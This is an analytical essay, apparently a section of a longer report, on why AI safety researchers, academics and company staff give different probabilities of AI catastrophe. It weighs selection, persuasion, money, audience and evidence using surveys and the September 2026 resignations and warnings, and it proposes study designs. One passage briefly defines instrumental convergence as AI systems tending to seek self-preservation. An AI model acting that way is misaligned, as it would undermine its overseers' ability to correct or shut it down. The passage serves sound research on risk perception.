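| Selection | People who fear AI choose safety work | Recruits are worried before they start, and the job doesn't change their numbers |
| Shared arguments | Colleagues persuade one another | Recruits' numbers move towards their team's, even in anonymous answers |
| Money | Pay, grants or shares reward a view | Numbers change when the reward changes |
| Audience | People adjust the number for whoever is listening | The same person gives different numbers in public and in private |
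| Evidence | The job gives access to facts that outsiders lack | Insiders predict related results better, and outsiders who see the facts move towards them |

Selection alone can produce a large gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers give catastrophe a 30% chance and the other 900 give it 2%. If 40 of the worried researchers and 18 of the others go into safety work, the average is 21% among safety researchers and 4% among everyone else, although nobody has changed their mind or misreported a belief. Outsiders would have little reason to move towards the 21% in this case, but they would have good reason to if the gap came from evidence that only safety researchers had seen.

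### Which way each route pushes

In the next table, "up" means towards a higher probability of catastrophe, and so usually towards a lower probability of alignment success. The entries are what we might expect given people's circumstances, not findings.

| | Safety staff at AI companies | Independent safety researchers | University AI researchers | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Up, but less than for independents | Up | Down | Up |
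| Shared arguments | Usually up | Up | Usually down | Up |
| Money | Either way | Up | Down, unless a safety grant pays them | Up |
| Audience | Down in the press | Down with officials, up with peers | Down | Up with supporters |
| Evidence | Whichever way unpublished results point | Weak effect | Weak effect | Weak effect |

The effect of a researcher's role is hardest to judge at AI companies. Someone who thinks it reckless to build advanced AI is unlikely to take a job there, so a company's safety team should be more worried than most AI researchers but less worried than independent safety researchers. Employees who own shares gain if customers and regulators think the products are safe, which pushes their risk estimates down. They also gain if investors think the products are extremely powerful, which may push those estimates up. The safety team's budget depends on managers taking the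 danger seriously.

University researchers who work on AI outside safety research may fear that talk of extinction will cost them funding or bring regulation, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists this fear as one possible source of biased objections. A professor with a grant for safety research has an incentive to emphasize the risk. Campaigners depend on supporters who already share their fear, and a campaigner whose estimate of the probability of extinction fell to 0.1% might have to find other work.

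Decision analysts use the term "motivational bias" for the effect of such rewards on a stated judgement, and distinguish it from cognitive biases such as anchoring, which affect people even when they have nothing to gain. Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt reviewed both kinds in 2015. The motivational biases they list include wishful thinking about good outcomes and exaggeration of bad ones out of caution. For example, a safety researcher who believes the probability of extinction is 10% might say 20% because underestimating it seems the worse mistake. The remedies Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest include asking experts with different points of view and splitting the question into parts. In the interview method that Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein published in 1975, the analyst looks for such motives before asking for any number.

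### Employers and specialities in Bensinger's survey

In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, people working on long-term AI risk gave their probability that the future will be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Their answers can be compared by employer.

| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 80% | 70% |
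| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |

The mean estimate among MIRI respondents was almost four times that among OpenAI respondents, although both groups work on AI risk. Only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, yet without them the survey's overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. A figure for "safety researchers" therefore depends heavily on how many of them come from each organisation.

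The gap between MIRI and OpenAI staff could have several explanations. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless may prefer MIRI to a company that builds advanced AI. Staff at each organization hear different arguments from their colleagues, and OpenAI's staff had a financial interest in the company's success. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

Bensinger also recorded whether people did technical or strategic work. At the organisations he had originally meant to survey, ten of 15 technical safety researchers, but only one of four strategy researchers, gave more than a 10% chance that too little technical research would ruin the future. Technical researchers may overrate the importance of their own subject, but chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18% of the time.

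In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations would assign a similar claim a probability above 10%. Only 58% of the technical and strategy researchers did. He thinks the field changed in the meantime and that he should have been less confident. He works at MIRI, so he may also have judged the whole field partly by the people around him.

### Numbers for the public and numbers for friends

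Bensinger suspected that experts who publish their probabilities are more optimistic than those who don't. He argued that someone sounds like a sober scientist when they call a risk small but worth attention, but like a crank when they call it likely. Pessimists may also keep quiet because they fear starting a panic or don't want to spend hours defending an unusual view.

One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about giving true figures in a similar survey in August 2020 because they might make the community look weird. The researcher gave them anyway, including 65% for things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. But in two conversations with people who seemed likely to dislike high numbers, the researcher gave unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI and noticed only afterwards. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how someone could adjust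 a number for an audience without meaning to.

If many experts do this, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. Consistent with this, another researcher found that Bensinger's results ranked roughly fourth from the top when compared with about 15 earlier estimates. There is also evidence against it, because three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's.

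Bensinger's survey was also not fully anonymous. He removed names from the answers before publishing them, so at least some respondents had told him who they were. Respondents also knew that he considered the risk high, and he acknowledged that this could have influenced them. They might give a worried colleague higher estimates of the risk, even if they would give journalists lower ones.

### Familiarity with the arguments

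If shared arguments matter, researchers who know the case for AI risk should be more worried than those who don't. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About 10% of those who received the survey by email responded. Participants rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below measure agreement and can't be converted into probabilities.

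| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of these researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, which also funded the study. People apply to such a fellowship because they already care about the subject.

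Across the whole sample, respondents who were more familiar with the concepts tended to be more concerned. One concept was scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

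Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. The data fit this, but they would also fit if people who were already worried read more of the research. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their concern to not knowing the engineering.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment suggests that five minutes of reading changes few people's opinions, but it didn't test what effect years of conversation with worried colleagues might have.

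### Companies, universities and other professions

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI automating AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to this automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

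Participants mentioned all five routes in their explanations. Some said that strong believers in rapid progress leave universities for the companies, which would make views within each place more uniform. One company researcher said that his leaders encouraged staff to discuss the dangers, whereas a doctoral student said that academics who raise them risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another company researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have good reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. A former company researcher pointed instead to evidence, saying that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false.

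These accounts show that a researcher's role could plausibly affect their stated probability in these ways, but not by how much. Some are second-hand, such as a company employee's idea of what academics fear. The researchers invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, though they asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

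The Forecasting Research Institute found no such divide in LEAP, its much larger expert panel. In the panel's first three surveys, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It made 408 comparisons, each between two professions on one question about AI progress. Of these, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The institute concluded that the professions mostly expected similar futures.

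That is good evidence against large differences but weaker evidence against modest ones. With about 75 people in each of two groups, the institute would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of nearly half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies, and safety researchers were not a separate group. The questions were also about AI progress, on which researchers can easily agree whether or not they are worried.

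LEAP's experts differed sharply from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Amodei may know more about unreleased systems, but his company also sells AI. Selection could also explain the difference, since people who expect AI to have very large effects are more likely to start an AI company.

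For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers from across the field to name their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk. To the surprise of the team at University College London, researchers and the public assessed and ranked the risks in similar ways. The two groups differed more over AI's benefits. Working in AI therefore doesn't seem to make existential risk a person's main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues think that surveys asking for probabilities of existential risk hide how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are.

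### Who receives a survey and who answers it

A survey's sample also depends on whom the organisers invite and who chooses to answer. Some researchers told Scientific American that AI Impacts' 2023 survey had attracted the wrong mix of respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She objected that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to have time for a survey.

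An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers gives her suspicion some support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents. The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She added that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think, and that her team had invited researchers from more conferences than before. Her reply addresses the organisers' bias better than the possibility that people worried about AI were keener to respond.

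Differences in who chose to answer could have a large effect on the results. About 41% of the respondents to one question gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment. If people with that opinion were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they made up only 26% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. If they were half as likely, they made up 58%. The vague invitation and the $50 payment should have reduced this problem, but nobody knows by how much.

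Survey organisers have long been aware that their results depend on who replies. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the letter they sent for their survey of 2012 and 2013. In it, they warned prominent researchers that the results would reflect the field only if nearly everyone replied, and urged them to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided.

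The survey at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security drew a similar complaint. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading supporters of those ideas, polled them, and reported that leaders in the field agreed. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought the critic had overstated it, because attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, many attendees had formed their opinions beforehand, and many had probably answered before reading the essays. Another attendee thought the summit decently represented about half of five important schools of thought on AI risk.

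### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but tell him in private that they are afraid. If he is right, the probabilities they state in public understate the risk they believe in. But nobody else can check these conversations, and he didn't say how much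 the public and private statements differed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. His colleague Samuel Marks said that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

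Marks's remark has several possible explanations. Senior staff may see more evidence, such as results from unreleased models. They may also have joined when few people outside a small community took AI risk seriously, in which case selection would explain their concern. Money seems a less likely explanation if owning shares mainly encourages people to sound reassuring, since senior employees usually own more of them. Marks published no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the pattern is real.

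Critics accused the companies of exaggerating the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune reported that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. Others told VandeHei and Allen that the companies wanted regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

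Not all of these critics think the researchers are lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks can be real and argues that a warning can be an advertisement whether or not anyone intends it: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside what executives believe and argues that talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, just as opposition to data centres is growing. She is criticising the choice of subject, so her criticism could be fair even if Hubinger's number were exactly right.

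Some facts count against a simple financial motive. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer gains if the company's value rises. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company too. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence reflects badly on a company that presents itself as the careful one. Lennard herself notes that AI share prices fell during the warnings.

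Other facts support the critics' suspicion of the companies. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores complains that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. If Bores is right, a company's calls for regulation deserve little trust, but OpenAI's lobbying is very weak evidence of what a researcher at Anthropic believes.

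### How one number attracts opposite charges

Critics could argue that Hubinger's figure is too high because frightening products attract investors, or too low because senior staff soften their words. Three hypothetical researchers illustrate why we can't determine from the figure alone which criticism is right.

| Private belief | What the researcher does | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Adds seven points to make the technology sound powerful | "More than 10%" |
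| 11% | Reports it honestly | "More than 10%" |
| 40% | Gives only a lower limit, to sound sensible | "More than 10%" |

A researcher who believes the probability is 40% can truthfully say it is "more than 10%", because that phrase covers every number above 10%. Asking for an exact probability would remove this ambiguity, but not the motives that may shape the researcher's answer.

A critic can accuse an AI company's employee of bias after almost any answer. If the employee gives a high probability that alignment will fail, the critic can call it marketing, and if the employee gives a low one, the critic can say the employee is protecting the share price. A critic who would accuse the employee either way learns nothing from the answer. But the two accusations imply opposite predictions about private beliefs. If employees exaggerate the risk in public, their private probabilities of failure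 should be lower than their public ones, and if they understate it, their private probabilities should be higher.

Comparing public estimates from well-known people gives only a rough test of whether role matters. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who doesn't run an AI company, recently gave 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei's estimate is therefore closer to Hinton's than to LeCun's, even though he and LeCun both lead AI companies. A person's job clearly doesn't determine their estimate, but these are only a few individuals, and they may not mean the same thing by doom. Hinton called all such estimates a "gut feeling".

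### Studies that could separate the routes

Researchers could measure the effect of an audience by telling a random half of a group of experts that their answers will be published with their names, and promising the other half anonymity. The study would need many participants because experts disagree widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points in the answers at the February summit. With that much variation, each half would need about 92 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, and about 370 for a five-point effect.

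Safety research is also a small field, so people may not trust a promise of anonymity. One solution is to let chance hide their answers. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they say truthfully whether their probability of catastrophe is above 25%. On tails, they say yes whatever they believe. If x is the share whose probability really is above 25%, then:

share who say yes = 1/2 + x/2

If 62% say yes, then x, the estimated share whose honest answer is yes, is 24%, but nobody can tell what any particular person who said yes believes. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 100 people, its standard error is about ten percentage points, compared with four for the direct question.

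Surveying people before and after they change jobs would help separate the effect of a job from the selection of people into it. Suppose applicants to a company's safety team put the probability of catastrophe at 15% on average, and those who are hired put it at 30% a year later. Over the same year, similar applicants who were narrowly rejected move from 15% to 22%. News available to everyone would then account for about seven points of the rise among those hired, and the job for about eight. If AI researchers in general had put the probability at 5% at the start, the ten-point gap between them and the applicants would have existed before anyone was hired.

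Tracking when people later change their probabilities could help show how much of the eight-point difference comes from colleagues, money or evidence. Someone who moves from a worried team to a calmer one in the same company keeps the same shares and much of the same access to information, so a change in their probability would suggest that colleagues influenced it. A change when shares vest would suggest that money did. If everyone who sees a particular test result changes their probability in the same direction, whatever shares they own, evidence is the more likely cause. Researchers would also need to survey former employees, because a company that loses its most worried staff will look more optimistic even if nobody changes their mind.

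Scored questions offer another test. Organisers could ask company staff and academics to predict the results of alignment experiments due within a year, and randomly choose who gets paid for accuracy. If the two groups' forecasts are far apart without payment but close together with it, part of their disagreement did not reflect sincere belief. If company staff are also more accurate, they probably have useful evidence. To check, organisers could show confidential results to a random selection of the academics and see whether their forecasts move towards those of the staff. This test only works for questions whose answers will be known soon.

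Finally, surveys could ask everyone to disclose their interests, including past employers, grants, campaigning, and unvested shares. Readers of Coxon's interview with Mills, for example, learned that he had given up one financial interest and kept another. Disclosure would let researchers compare people in similar jobs who do and don't own shares, though it wouldn't remove bias. It would also make anonymity harder, because only one person may have worked at two particular companies and won a particular grant. Organisers could protect respondents by publishing their interests in broad categories.

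### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

Someone's motive for predicting that alignment will succeed affects how much we can learn from the prediction when we can't check the reasons behind it. The motive doesn't affect whether alignment succeeds, just as an umbrella seller's obvious motive for predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that a company's unpublished test results are alarming, and then one of its employees issues a public warning. How much you should change your estimate depends on how likely that employee was to issue a warning if the results were alarming, and how likely if they were not.

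| Employee | Chance of warning if results are alarming | Chance of warning if they are not | Your probability that they are alarming, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Would warn whatever happened | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Gains from reassuring | 40% | 5% | 89% |

Even if an employee would have given a warning whatever the results were, hearing it leaves your probability at 50%, where it started, and gives you no reason to conclude that the results were fine. A warning counts for most when it comes from someone who gains by reassuring people. For the same reason, reassurance counts for more when it comes from a campaigner than from a company's chief executive.

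A researcher's interests are a reason to discount only the claims that readers must take on trust. Anyone can examine an argument or repeat a published experiment without knowing who paid for it. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" depends on his private judgement, so his interests matter when readers decide how much weight to give it. His statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is easier to test, because the company could disprove it by publishing a plan.
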